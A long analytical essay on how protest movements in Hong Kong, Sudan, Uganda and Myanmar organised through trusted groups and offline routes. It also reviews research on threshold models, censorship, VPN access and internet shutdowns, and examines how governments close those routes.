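The best evidence of how Hong Kong's groups worked comes from the interviews in *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues, 2021). The researchers spoke to 11 participants between December 2019 and July 2020, seven of whom had been on the front line, where protesters risked direct clashes with the police. The interviews were remote, in English, and lasted 39 to 87 minutes. The researchers took notes instead of recording, and one of them sorted the material into recurring themes. They had approached more than 60 people, many of whom declined because they feared for their safety. The most cautious protesters are probably missing, so the study is more useful for showing how groups worked than how common each practice was.

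All 11 used Telegram, which lets people hide their phone numbers. They belonged to public groups of up to 50,000 members, where they assumed the police were reading everything. Members voted on what to do next, and a poll could soon draw several thousand votes. The crowd acted on the result so quickly that police monitoring mattered less than it would have for a plan made days ahead.

Front-line protesters also had private groups of five to thirty people, which admitted newcomers only after meeting them. One group first made newcomers work alongside it in the field several times, and another checked that they chanted the right slogans. Vetting took weeks or even months. During the city's 2014 protests, people had vetted strangers by looking at their Facebook profiles. By 2019 protesters hid their names online to avoid arrest, so they had to judge one another in person.

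Members then watched over each other during protests. One interviewee texted friends every hour and assumed that the police had arrested anyone who did not answer within two or three hours. Another scheduled a message to go out later and cancelled it on getting home safely. If someone went missing, the group's administrator removed them from the group and deleted its messages from their phone. This protected the others only if the phone was still online. Some protesters also wrongly believed that Telegram's group chats could have end-to-end encryption, which stops even the company from reading messages.

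Strangers sometimes had to trust each other without such checks. Volunteer drivers took protesters home when the police were searching public transport. The drivers sent their licence details to an administrator, who matched them with passengers. But undercover officers posed as drivers and arrested people. The front-line interviewees had all used the scheme anyway because they saw no alternative.

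The movement called itself leaderless, but Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the anonymous administrators of its Telegram groups were in effect its leaders. Large groups had several administrators, so that if the police caught one, the others could shut that person out. Hong Kong's groups combined trust built in the street with a foreign company's servers, which the authorities could not easily reach. The groups never had to work without Telegram, so it is hard to say how well they would have coped.

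### What ended the Hong Kong movement

Arrests did not end the movement by themselves. In November 2019 the police surrounded protesters at the Polytechnic University for nearly two weeks and arrested or took the names of more than a thousand people. This removed many of the most committed front-line protesters, and large street battles became rarer. But that same month opposition candidates won most of the seats in local elections, and on 1 January 2020 the organisers of a march claimed that more than a million people had joined. The police put the peak at about 60,000, still a large crowd after seven months of arrests.

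The pandemic emptied the streets soon afterwards. Hong Kong confirmed its first cases in late January, and many people stayed at home before the government told them to. At the end of March, the government banned public gatherings of more than four people, which gave the police a reason to break up almost any protest.

Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, with penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Thousands protested the next day, and the police arrested about 370 people, ten of them under the new law. Shops took down protest posters, and political groups began to disband. In early 2021 prosecutors charged 47 opposition figures over an unofficial primary election. That June the authorities arrested executives of the newspaper *Apple Daily* and froze its assets. The paper could not pay its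 staff and closed within days.

The law probably mattered most in the long run. If the pandemic had been the main obstacle, large protests should have returned once it eased. In March 2023, after the city had lifted its restrictions, the police allowed a march against a land reclamation project on condition that at most 100 people took part and wore numbered tags. Only about 80 came. This explanation is uncertain, because many activists had emigrated and others were tired or in prison. But the pandemic seems to have kept people at home until the law was in place, and the law then made it too dangerous to protest again.

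Police had arrested more than 10,000 people over the protests by then. The security law frightened even people who had never met an officer, because seeing so many arrests had made them believe the threat.

### Sudan's committees during a five-week shutdown

Protests against Sudan's President Omar al-Bashir began in December 2018. The army removed him in April 2019, while tens of thousands of people were occupying the area around its headquarters in Khartoum. The protesters stayed to demand civilian rule. On 3 June soldiers and militia attacked the sit-in and killed more than 100 people, and the authorities cut mobile internet across the country. NetBlocks (2019), which monitors internet access, recorded a partial return on 9 July, after 36 days. A few expensive fibre connections kept working throughout.

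The work moved to neighbourhood committees. Residents had set these up in January to plan march routes, according to The Irish Times' *Sudan internet blackout forces battered protesters into rethink*. In one district of Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, four committees each covered 50 to 60 households. They passed on news, gave money to the neediest families and built barricades. In Khartoum's Jabra district, residents set up a public meeting in a few hours during a power cut, according to AFP's *Sudan protesters to rekindle movement* (2019). They brought generators, loudspeakers and plastic chairs, lit the stage with car headlights and blocked the roads into the area.

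Committees also had to decide whom to admit. *Defensive Technology Use by Political Activists During the Sudanese Revolution*, by Daffalla, Simko and colleagues, draws on interviews with 13 activists. One said their committee invited the public to clean the streets every other week. The clean-ups showed that the protesters were peaceful and let members meet and judge volunteers before adding anyone to a private chat group.

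Phone calls and text messages still worked, which made this shutdown much easier to live with than the one in Iran. Eleven of the 13 activists relied on them, although 12 believed that the government had full access to both. Some spoke in code. Others reasoned that nobody could listen to every call when the whole country was talking about the killings, though people already on a police list could not count on that.

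People replaced group chats with phone trees. Rasha Adam, a Khartoum resident, told reporters that she texted news to 20 friends, each of whom was supposed to send it to another 20. After three rounds, a message could reach 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 people. The real number would be far lower, because friends have friends in common and some people don't forward texts. False news could spread the same way, and nobody could retract it.

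A union of technology workers sent almost a million texts from servers outside Sudan to pass on instructions from the movement's leaders and correct rumours, according to Global Voices' *Internet shutdowns in Sudan* (2020). But the main organising body's text lists missed many of its more than 800,000 Facebook followers. In *Letter from Africa*, a BBC column written in Khartoum during the shutdown, Salih says she had not yet received one of the texts.

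Checking a report could take a whole chain of acquaintances. To avoid being traced, one activist who wanted to confirm a death in another city asked a friend with family there, who asked a cousin, who found a doctor at the hospital. Each knew only the next, so the police could not have traced the question back from the doctor's phone, but confirming the death took a long time.

Mesh apps did not catch on. Six of the activists tried them and gave up. FireChat, the best known, had too few users nearby, as mesh apps usually do, and people could no longer download it. One activist began writing a new app, which was still in testing when the internet came back.

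The committees' greatest success came on 30 June, when tens of thousands of people, and perhaps many more, marched in Khartoum and other cities despite the shutdown. Less than a week later the generals agreed to share power with civilians. They were also under pressure from the African Union, which had suspended Sudan, and from foreign governments pushing for a deal. The turnout is strong evidence that neighbours can organise a mass protest with phone calls, texts and a date set several weeks ahead.

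### Protests in two places at once

Informal groups could also use public announcements in ways that outsiders missed. *Coordinated Dis-Coordination* (Hassan, 2023) draws on more than a hundred interviews and focus groups in Sudan, and on Hassan's own observation of the uprising. A national coalition of unions and parties published a schedule of protests, which the security forces could also read. Some neighbourhood groups took the date and time from the schedule but secretly gathered somewhere else. Others waited to see whether the police were attacking the main protest and, if so, started a second one in another district to draw officers away.

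These groups accepted a smaller crowd at the main protest because they believed this would tire the police and give people time to escape. Hassan shows that organisers reasoned this way, but it is harder to establish how many arrests or injuries they prevented. She expects the tactic to work best against security forces that are short of men and poor at surveillance. It also depended on the coalition publishing a schedule, because dozens of neighbourhoods would otherwise have struggled to agree on a time.

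### Small protests in Uganda

Members of a small protest movement cannot hide in a crowd. Mbabazi and Jensen (2026), in *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests*, studied Ugandans who oppose a 1,443-kilometre crude oil pipeline to the Tanzanian coast. Mbabazi spent five weeks in Kampala in July and August 2024 and interviewed 13 activists. Eleven were front-line protesters, mostly students, and the police had arrested all eleven at least once. A typical protest had about 20 people. Fewer than 30 people were active in the movement, so the study covers a large share of it.

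The main threat to activists came from people rather than software. Strangers showed a photograph of one activist to neighbours in the same building and asked about it. After leaving prison, another activist kept seeing the same car parked near home. Callers threatened activists' parents, and one father stopped paying university fees. The arrests were certain. Activists also believed that the state tapped their phones, but some of their evidence, such as odd noises on the line, was weak. To avoid being found, activists moved house, changed motorbike taxis mid-journey and asked friends to sign their leases.

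For each protest, between four and seven people met in person to choose the time and place. They told others only the night before, and each of them then told the people on their own list. This limited the time an informer would have to act. In August 2024 the organisers invited more than 50 people, including many newcomers whom civil society groups had recruited. The police stopped the minibuses minutes before they arrived and arrested 47 people.

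Some activists suspected that a newcomer had leaked the plan, although nobody proved it. The suspicion is plausible even if each person is quite reliable. If everyone who knows a plan has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, a group of seven keeps the secret 70% of the time and a group of 50 only 8% of the time. Even at 1% each, someone in the larger group leaks it about 40% of the time. Telling people at the last minute lowers each person's chance of leaking the plan, but people who had switched off mobile data to save money sometimes got the message too late.

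Leaving phones at home had a similar drawback. It kept the police from seizing contacts and plans, and in one protest offline methods protected the plan until the day. But when the police stopped the leading vehicle, nobody inside could warn the others to change the plan, and the police caught the remaining vehicles too.

### Myanmar: from strikes to war

Many of Myanmar's first acts of resistance needed very little coordination. Days after the coup of February 2021, doctors and nurses at state hospitals stopped work, and teachers, railway staff, bank workers and civil servants followed. Teachers could stay at home without couriers or secret meetings, and their colleagues could see that they had not come in. By May the junta had suspended more than 125,000 schoolteachers, according to an official of the teachers' federation.

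The strikes crippled hospitals, schools and banks for months. The junta dismissed strikers, issued arrest warrants and sent soldiers to evict railway workers from state housing in Yangon. Strikers lost their salaries, and donations were never enough for everyone. Some went back to work. Many did not, but the junta's power rested on its soldiers, few of whom joined the strike, so the army kept fighting.

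Neighbours also organised by banging pots and pans from their windows at eight each evening, which let people who were afraid to march hear how many others agreed with them. After the junta released about 23,000 prisoners and began to arrest opponents at night, residents formed watch groups and used the same noise as an alarm. The noise carried far enough to warn a street.

Consumers refused to buy beer, phone cards and other products from companies linked to the army, and many households stopped paying for electricity. A beer boycott is easy to join and hard to punish, since no law can make people want a particular brand. The electricity boycott was easier to break because officials could cut off homes that did not pay.

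Opponents of the junta also shunned officers' families, which they called social punishment. Websites published relatives' names, photographs, workplaces and universities, and urged people to cut ties with them. The shunning may have embarrassed some families, but it also harmed relatives who had done nothing wrong. It required no proof, and people targeted by mistake had nobody to appeal to.

Myanmar's junta cut mobile data in mid-March 2021 and wireless broadband soon afterwards. Young activists started an underground newsletter called *Molotov*, which people printed and handed round. *Keyboard Fighters* (Guntrum, 2024), based on 16 interviews and 34 survey responses, describes activists who combined digital and analogue methods and quickly adopted new tools. Protesters in the cities switched to flash marches, which lasted a few minutes and ended before soldiers came.

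On 24 March protesters stayed at home instead. Shops closed and the streets of Yangon were almost empty. To join a silent strike, people need to know only the date, and soldiers have no crowd to shoot at. Activists repeated the strike several times. Before the first anniversary of the coup, the junta arrested dozens of shopkeepers who had announced that they would close, so others had to open or risk prison.

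The killings shifted organising from protest towards armed resistance. On 27 March 2021 alone, security forces killed more than 100 people. Many young protesters left for areas held by ethnic armed groups and learned to fight, and in September the NUG declared a "people's defensive war". Trust between friends was enough to form a local fighting unit or hide a wanted man, but not to supply weapons or decide which of several hundred units should attack where. Some groups also killed local officials and suspected informers, and relying on rumour to identify informers could lead them to kill the wrong person.

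In areas that the army lost, striking teachers and nurses ran schools and clinics for the resistance. The local networks there became something like a government, with their own territory and armed men to defend it.

### What trusted groups do badly

In all four countries, groups did best at work that a neighbourhood could finish alone, such as feeding a striker's family or getting people to a march on a date they already knew. People can see whether the food arrives. If one committee fails, the next can carry on, so it is also hard for the police to stop them all.

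Couriers and personal networks did worse when distant groups had to act together at short notice. Hong Kong's protesters could do this because they had Telegram, though some people ignored every vote. Uganda's activists could not turn back a minibus that was already on its way. A courier or phone tree can spread a plan, but it is too slow to change one after the police have reacted.

National strategy was harder still, partly because it required someone to speak and compromise for the whole movement. Sudan's coalition of unions and parties could negotiate with the generals in 2019, but the committees that had organised the street protests had no single spokesman. Many committee members disliked the resulting deal. In October 2021 the generals seized full power and cut the internet again, and within a week the committees helped to bring out very large crowds. The committees then took until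 February 2022 to publish a political charter for Khartoum, and most of that year to agree on a common text with committees elsewhere.

Better communications might have sped this up, but they would not have resolved the disagreements, and no charter could make the army leave. Formal leaders are also vulnerable because the police know whom to arrest. Hong Kong's registered parties and unions were among the first to dissolve under the security law.

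In April 2023 war broke out between Sudan's army and its main militia. Many committee members joined local "emergency response rooms", which ran communal kitchens and helped people flee the fighting. The rooms have fed many people in places aid agencies could not reach, but they have had no means of ending the war.

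## Does control fail if some people escape it?

Some people have got round the controls in every country described so far. Iranians sent video out by satellite, Burmese donors paid through hundi brokers, and Sudanese neighbours used phone trees to fill the streets. These cases support step 2 of the argument that control needs force, which is that people can move what matters to them off a ruler's systems. But a ruler can tolerate a lot of evasion, because how much an escape matters depends on whether it leads other people to act. One person who breaks a window in front of an angry crowd may trouble him more than a thousand who read banned news at home.

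### How a crowd tips

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) presents the best-known model of how one person's action sets off another's. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows, but thresholds vary because some people want the outcome more than others and some have more to lose from arrest.

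Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody joins the first rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of rioters drops from 100 to one.

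A ruler facing the original crowd therefore only has to break the chain early, which he can do without winning anyone over, frightening everybody or knowing who is in the chain. A new penalty that raised every threshold by one would leave nobody willing to go first.

Chance can also prevent a riot. Granovetter supposes a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and draws random crowds of 100 from it. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0%, so no riot starts. In another 14%, one person does, but nobody has the 1% threshold needed to join them. So about half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, though all come from the same city. The absence of a riot is therefore weak evidence that people are content or that a ruler's controls are working.

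Large crowds are harder to stop than the example suggests, because people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose thresholds averaged 25% of the group. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups of 100 ended with nearly everybody taking part, and the rest stalled. When people acted against their threshold about 3% of the time, all the groups of 100 reached full participation, because somebody nearly always joined on impulse when the group would otherwise have stalled. Groups of 1,000 got there faster, but groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before.

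If real crowds behave like this, removing one link will not hold back people in a packed square for long, and a ruler does better to keep them in groups too small for a chance impulse to start a protest. Curfews, bans on gatherings and internet shutdowns all partly do this. However, the simulation favours protesters, because everyone can see how many others have joined and the police never arrest anybody.

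### What private escape does not reveal

Whether a person's threshold is met depends on what they can see others doing, and most people under a harsh government hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for expressing a view in public that one does not hold in private, because of social pressure or fear. He used it to explain why the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. People had hidden their opposition from their neighbours as well as from the police, so nobody knew how many others shared it. When a few protests showed that the opposition was larger than it had looked, people who had been waiting joined in, which persuaded others to join.

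Most offline evasion does not reveal that hidden opposition. A shopkeeper who keeps his savings in banknotes and listens to an exile radio station still hangs the ruler's portrait behind the counter, where his customers see it. The man next door may be quietly listening to the same station. Both have then escaped the censor, but each still believes he is alone in opposing the ruler.

Evasion can also be so common that it reveals little about who would protest. If nine in ten Iranian internet users have a VPN, as some estimates suggest, everyone knows that their neighbours break the rules. But people use VPNs to sell clothes on Instagram and watch films, so a neighbour who has one may not be willing to protest.

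An act can affect other people's thresholds only if it is both visible and clearly political. The pot-banging in Myanmar was both, and so were the queues of Hong Kong protesters paying cash for single tickets. Such acts also expose the people who do them, so activists evading a control often have to choose between staying safe and showing others that they are not alone.

### Fear, friction and flooding

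In *Censored* (2018), a book on China's internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into three tools. Fear is the threat of punishment for speaking or reading. Friction makes information harder to reach, for example through pages that load badly or search results that leave things out. Flooding buries information under other material. In a 2017 study, Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, most of which praise the country or change the subject instead of arguing with critics.

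Fear works only if people know about the threat, and they can infer from it which subjects the government worries about. Roberts argues that the Chinese authorities therefore threaten mainly journalists and other prominent people, and use friction and flooding on ordinary readers. A student whose search fails may blame the connection, or never learn that the information exists.

Friction works even though determined people get past it, because most people are not that determined. Suppose 1,000 people would read an article about a corrupt mayor if it opened with one click. If they must instead learn that it exists, install a VPN and wait for a slow page, and each step deters 70% of the people who reach it, the article will have only 1,000 × 0.3³ = 27 readers, who probably disliked the mayor already.

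The other 973 matter more to the ruler. They are mildly curious people who might have talked about the article at work or joined a protest that already had a few hundred people in it. In Granovetter's terms, their thresholds lie between those of the activists and everyone else. Friction can therefore keep the activists from drawing a crowd, even if they remain free to read whatever they like.

### Free access for students in Beijing

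About 3% to 5% of Chinese internet users were getting past the national filter at a time when some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month. Perhaps even small obstacles put the rest off, or perhaps most people didn't want what the filter blocked. The economists Chen and Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018) by removing the obstacles.

In November 2015 the researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, most of them from one of the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get around censorship and divided the other 1,476 at random. About two-thirds received a fast, reliable VPN free for 18 months, and software recorded which foreign sites they visited. Some of this group, chosen at random, were also encouraged for four months to read foreign news. They first received newsletters about blocked sites, then took four quizzes,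 each paying $2.50 for an answer they could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

Among students who got free VPN access without encouragement, 55% activated it. In the same weeks, 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated theirs. About a quarter of those who activated the VPN hardly used it later, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly visited foreign news sites. So out of every 100 students given free access, about 40 kept using it and at most two regularly read the news that the government was blocking. The other active users used Google, YouTube and Facebook.

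Encouragement changed this, though the newsletters alone did little. Once the quizzes began, students who had activated the tool read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free period ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to continue. Chen and Yang conclude that students had undervalued foreign news because they were not used to reading it. They doubt that fear was the main obstacle, since $2.50 would hardly have overcome it.

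They also point out that 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool to look at pornography, so students did not seem to worry about being monitored. But a student may reasonably fear a record of political reading more than a record of viewing pornography, which weakens this evidence. China has also tightened its rules on VPNs since the experiment.

Students who read the news learned more about censored events, came to trust the government less and expected slower economic growth. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that they were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad but no more likely to plan to protest. A critic who emigrates is usually less dangerous to a ruler than one who stays and organises.

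The news also spread slowly. If a student followed foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang could track the spread only between roommates, so they may have missed students who told friends elsewhere. They used the roommate estimate in a simple model of the student population. In the model, giving many more students free access would barely have changed what the population knew, while giving everyone access and encouragement would eventually have informed nearly all of them. The model leaves out any government response, though a government that saw every student in Beijing reading the *New York Times* would surely act.

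Chen and Yang also asked some students in the study directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9% said no. Others saw the same statement in a list and reported only how many items they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any individual thought. By that method, an estimated 69.7% did not completely trust the government. The students were evidently willing to admit distrust to a researcher in confidence, which is much easier than admitting it in front of other students. But distrust was already common among them before anyone gave them a VPN, and it had not led to open opposition.

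The participants were young, well-off and mostly elite students in a quiet period, and 24% of them dropped out of the surveys. The result may not hold for people whose village has just lost its land, or on the day after a massacre.

### Studies of shutdowns and protest

An internet shutdown affects everyone at once, and it usually comes when people are already angry. The most discussed case is Egypt, where protesters had been gathering in Cairo's Tahrir Square since 25 January 2011. In the early hours of the 28th, Hosni Mubarak's government cut the internet and mobile phones across the country. By six that evening the crowds had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

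Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown helped to spread the protests. Slee (2011), reviewing an early version of the argument, summarises its evidence that the protests went from one main gathering to eight in different parts of Cairo. According to Hassanpour, the shutdown angered people who had kept out of politics, forced them outside to find out what was happening, and scattered the protests too widely for the police to handle.

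His explanation relies on thresholds. Suppose Mona will protest if 30% of the people she is in touch with are protesting. She follows 100 people online and ten of them are protesting, so she stays at home. When the network goes down, she can see only the ten households on her street. People from four of them are marching, so she joins. If she lived on a quiet street, the blackout would keep her at home even if enough of the people she followed online were protesting. A blackout can therefore start protests in some districts and suppress them in others.

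But 28 January was a Friday, and organisers had already called for marches from mosques across the city after midday prayers. The Muslim Brotherhood, the largest opposition movement, had just backed them. Crowds would probably have formed in many districts even if the phones had been working. Slee found the argument possible but was not convinced, and evidence from one day in one city can't settle it.

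Jan Rydzak's 2019 study of India covered many more cases, because Indian officials order local shutdowns so often. He compared how unrest developed day by day with and without a shutdown. Riots became more frequent in the days after a shutdown, and each successive day had significantly more of them than when the network stayed on. He argues that this is because a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot. Its organisers have to agree on a route, bring stewards and calm people down, which is hard without phones.

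In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) plotted daily counts of demonstrations and riots in Africa before, during and after internet shutdowns between January 2017 and May 2019. The counts came from ACLED, which records political violence and protest from news and other reports. Overall, they found no clear effect in either direction. Where protests had been going on for some time, they usually either surged or continued as before once a shutdown began. In Ethiopia in December 2017, for instance, a social media block had no visible effect on demonstrations in Oromia, and one of the two busiest days of protest fell in the middle of the block.

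Sudan was Rydzak and colleagues' main case. The authorities blocked social media there for 68 days from December 2018, months before the full mobile internet cut that followed the June massacre. Protests took place on 95 of the uprising's 113 days, and three of the four biggest surges came during the block. Protesters became less violent, the opposite of what Rydzak had found in India. Rydzak and colleagues credit the Sudanese Professionals Association, a coalition of 17 unions that could set a schedule and enforce discipline. The protests also became more concentrated in the capital, whose share of events rose from 11% in December to 30.5% in March, whereas Hassanpour's theory predicts that they would scatter.

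The surges are weaker evidence than they seem. The block was in place for 60% of the uprising, so if the four biggest surges had fallen on random days, there would have been an almost 50% chance that at least three fell during the block. The figures are therefore consistent with the block having no effect, which would still be a failure for the government that ordered it. Rydzak and colleagues also studied only countries where people were already protesting, and they say they did not set out to establish a statistical link.

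In a 2015 paper on Syria, Anita Gohdes studied killings instead of protests. She combined daily records of deaths with information on when the national network went down, and estimated how many killings had gone unrecorded. Government forces killed significantly more people around the blackouts, especially in areas where they were fighting armed opponents. She concludes that the government timed the blackouts to support its offensives. Her design can't distinguish a blackout that makes killing easier from one ordered because an attack is about to start, so it can't show what the blackouts themselves achieved.

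### Why the studies disagree

Governments tend to cut the internet after intense demonstrations that threaten their hold on power, according to Good Authority's *Why are so many African leaders shutting off the Internet in 2019* (2019). *Internet shutdowns in Africa* (2026) lists elections, coups and ethnic conflict as other predictable times for shutdowns. This timing can make shutdowns look more or less effective than they are. Protests come in bursts, with a day or two of large crowds and then a rest, so a shutdown ordered at the peak will seem to have worked when people go home, though they would have gone home anyway. If officials order it the night before a big planned march, as in Cairo, the shutdown will seem to have caused the march.

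Violence makes the comparison harder still, as it did for Iran in January 2026. Soldiers often attack at about the time the network goes down, and a massacre can frighten people off the streets or enrage them.

The shutdowns also differ. Egypt's government cut phones and internet together, while Sudan's blocked social media but left calls, texts and VPNs working. Blackouts make protests harder to count, because reporters learn of fewer when nobody can send pictures, and they are more likely to miss a peaceful gathering in a small town than a deadly riot. Missing reports could hide protests that a shutdown failed to stop. They could also account for some of the extra violence in India, if riots were still reported but marches were not.

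Studies of places that gained a network avoid some of these problems. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied VK, Russia's largest social network, during the protests of 2011 and 2012. VK had spread unevenly, partly because its founder's fellow students came from some cities more than others, which had little to do with local politics. The researchers found that 10% more VK users in a city led to about 19% more protesters, apparently because the network made protests easier to organise. This suggests that cutting off a network should hurt protesters, but it doesn't contradict the claim that a sudden cut can backfire, because people who lose a network overnight react differently from people who never had one.

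Exam-season shutdowns could offer a cleaner test of how shutdowns affect protest. Officials order them to prevent cheating, on dates set by the school calendar, so they do not follow unrest. But protests are rare on most exam days, so a researcher would need many years of data to see a difference.

Much of the recent work documents shutdowns without measuring their effect on protest. Context's *Africa's internet shutdowns double in less than a decade* reports a new book's count of 28 shutdowns in Africa in 2024, up from 14 in 2016. Polity's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026) reports 21 in Sudan alone over ten years and describes activists turning to VPNs, satellite links and foreign SIM cards. Because Sudan has had so many shutdowns, some partial and some total, researchers might be able to compare the two kinds within one society.

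### When partial escape is enough

The evidence that blackouts bring people onto the streets is suggestive, and there are good reasons to expect this effect. Unlike a filtered search, a shutdown is something everyone notices at the same moment, and everyone knows that the others have noticed. People may also take it as a sign that the government is frightened. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’*, argues that Mubarak's blackout had such mobilising side effects.

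A sudden block can also teach people to evade. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied China's block of Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Millions of users got VPNs to keep sharing photographs, which also let them open Twitter and Facebook. China had long blocked both, and few of these users had tried to reach them before. Bitchat's record use during India's local shutdowns in July 2026 may be a similar case. Friction seems to work much better at keeping people from things they have never had than from things they use every day.

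Scattered gatherings give a protest more chances to grow. If each has an independent 10% chance of turning into a mass protest, eight gatherings have a 57% chance of producing at least one. The people who start such protests don't have to be well connected, either. *Spontaneous Collective Action*, a study of daily protests in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa in 2010 and 2011, found that people at the edge of social networks could generate protest, while those at the centre had no effect on its level. If this is right, arresting the best-known activists and closing their accounts may miss the people who can generate protest.

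The cost to the state is a weaker reason to expect control to fail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown cost about $90 million. But Cameroon cut off its English-speaking regions from the internet for 93 days in 2017, and Chad blocked social media for 16 months from 2018. Both presidents kept power throughout. Courts have sometimes added legal obstacles. Zimbabwe's high court ruled the shutdown of January 2019 illegal, but the government had already used it to cover a crackdown.

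Rydzak and colleagues list four long-serving leaders who fell after demonstrations and network disruptions, namely Mubarak, Yahya Jammeh in the Gambia, Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan. Ali Bongo stayed in power in Gabon. These cases don't prove that shutdowns bring leaders down, because leaders who face a serious threat are also the most likely to order them. They also don't prove that protesters can win without the network, since Egypt's internet came back nine days before Mubarak resigned, and Sudan's government lifted its block on social media about six weeks before the army removed Bashir. But in both countries the protests outlasted the shutdown and were still drawing crowds when the generals decided to remove the president.

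## What closes the offline routes, and how much of it takes physical force?

A government that cannot read a movement's messages or see its payments may still be able to cut off the banknotes, satellite dishes and couriers it relies on. Step 3 of the argument that control needs force is that only physical enforcement can do this. Governments have used soldiers to close some routes and administrative measures to close others, depending mostly on who supplies the route.

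### Measures against each route

In the table, "narrowed" means that people went on using the route at greater cost or in smaller numbers.

| Route | Measure | Must an enforcer be present? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Stop sending new notes to a region (Arakan) | No | Narrowed |
| Cash | Cancel notes (India, Nigeria) | No | Narrowed for months, for everyone |
| Cash | Search travellers at checkpoints | Yes | Narrowed |
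| Hundi | Close brokers' bank accounts | No | Closed only the part that uses banks |
| Hundi | Offer a better official exchange rate | No | Narrowed |
| Hundi | Arrest brokers | Yes | Unclear |
| Mesh messaging | Remove the app or its code (India) | No | Narrowed for new users |
| Mesh messaging | Search phones | Yes | Narrowed |
| Satellite links | Jam the signal (Iran) | No | Narrowed, unevenly |
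| Satellite links | Have the company switch terminals off | No | Closed for those terminals |
| Satellite links | Search homes and seize dishes | Yes | Closed for those caught |
| Couriers | Checkpoints and bag searches | Yes | Narrowed |
| Couriers, informal groups | Informers and infiltrators | Partly | Narrowed |
| Informal groups | Inspect homes for unregistered guests (Myanmar) | Yes | Narrowed |

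Informers and infiltrators fall in between because they use no force themselves but rely on people who can. The undercover officers who posed as volunteer drivers in Hong Kong only had to offer lifts, but someone then had to arrest the passengers. Identity checks are similar. The clerk who met merchants in Tehran had no weapon, but the police would have had the name of any merchant who broke his pledge.

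A government can close a route from an office only if it can control something that every user continually needs. Every Starlink terminal needs SpaceX, the American company that owns the satellites. In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a large scam compound on the Thai border, and state media reported that soldiers had seized 30 sets of Starlink equipment. Within days SpaceX said it had switched off more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds. SpaceX was under pressure from American politicians, but the junta could not have ordered it to act. Three months later SpaceX gave Iranians free service against their government's wishes.

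Other suppliers have less power over people who already have what they need. A phone needs an app store only once to install an app, and worn banknotes circulate for years after the central bank stops sending new ones. Barter and couriers don't depend on any supplier the government can instruct, so step 3 holds well for them.

Some measures that look non-physical also rest on a threat of arrest. One test is whether a measure would still work if everybody knew that no officer would come to enforce it. Jamming, a shortage of banknotes and a better exchange rate would all still work. Iran's unrestricted SIM cards would still attract loyal users, because they would still get the reward. Myanmar's identity rules for mobile wallets would lose part of their effect, because people in hiding would no longer be afraid to apply.

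A warning by text message costs almost nothing to send, but it would lose nearly all of its power to frighten if the police had no station to summon people to. Radio Free Asia's *China steps up checks for people bypassing the 'Great Firewall'* (2024) describes a warning that provincial police in Hubei, in central China, sent to a phone user. It said the police had detected software for getting past the national filter, and told the user to stop using it or report to a police station.

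### Checkpoints in Myanmar

Soldiers, police and allied militia have run checkpoints on Myanmar's roads since the 2021 coup. For years they mostly glanced at faces and identity cards. In March 2025 police started looking travellers up on tablets connected to a national database that marks people wanted for arrest, as Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) reports. Most accounts call this the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS).

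On 2 May 2025 a bus carrying a woman whom Frontier Myanmar calls Mee Mee stopped at a checkpoint near Mawlamyine, in the south-east. She had left medical school to join the strikes against the coup. She saw a policeman typing details from passengers' cards into a tablet, but nobody stopped her. He checked only young men and women from regions where the resistance is strong, because checking everyone would have taken too long. At two minutes a person, a bus with 45 passengers would wait an hour and a half.

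Police in Mandalay Region reported 1,657 arrests at checkpoints between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. The total includes alleged deserters and ordinary criminals, and no figure exists for wanted people who got through. In late May, police in Shan State arrested a university student who had not known that she was listed in the database three years earlier for "financing terrorism".

It is doubtful how much of this depends on AI. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* attributes the Mandalay arrests to face-matching software, but Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were checking personal details against the database by hand. Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026), in *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, mention reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints and say the system's full effect is hard to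 measure. Officials checking names against a list on a tablet would be enough to explain most of the arrests.

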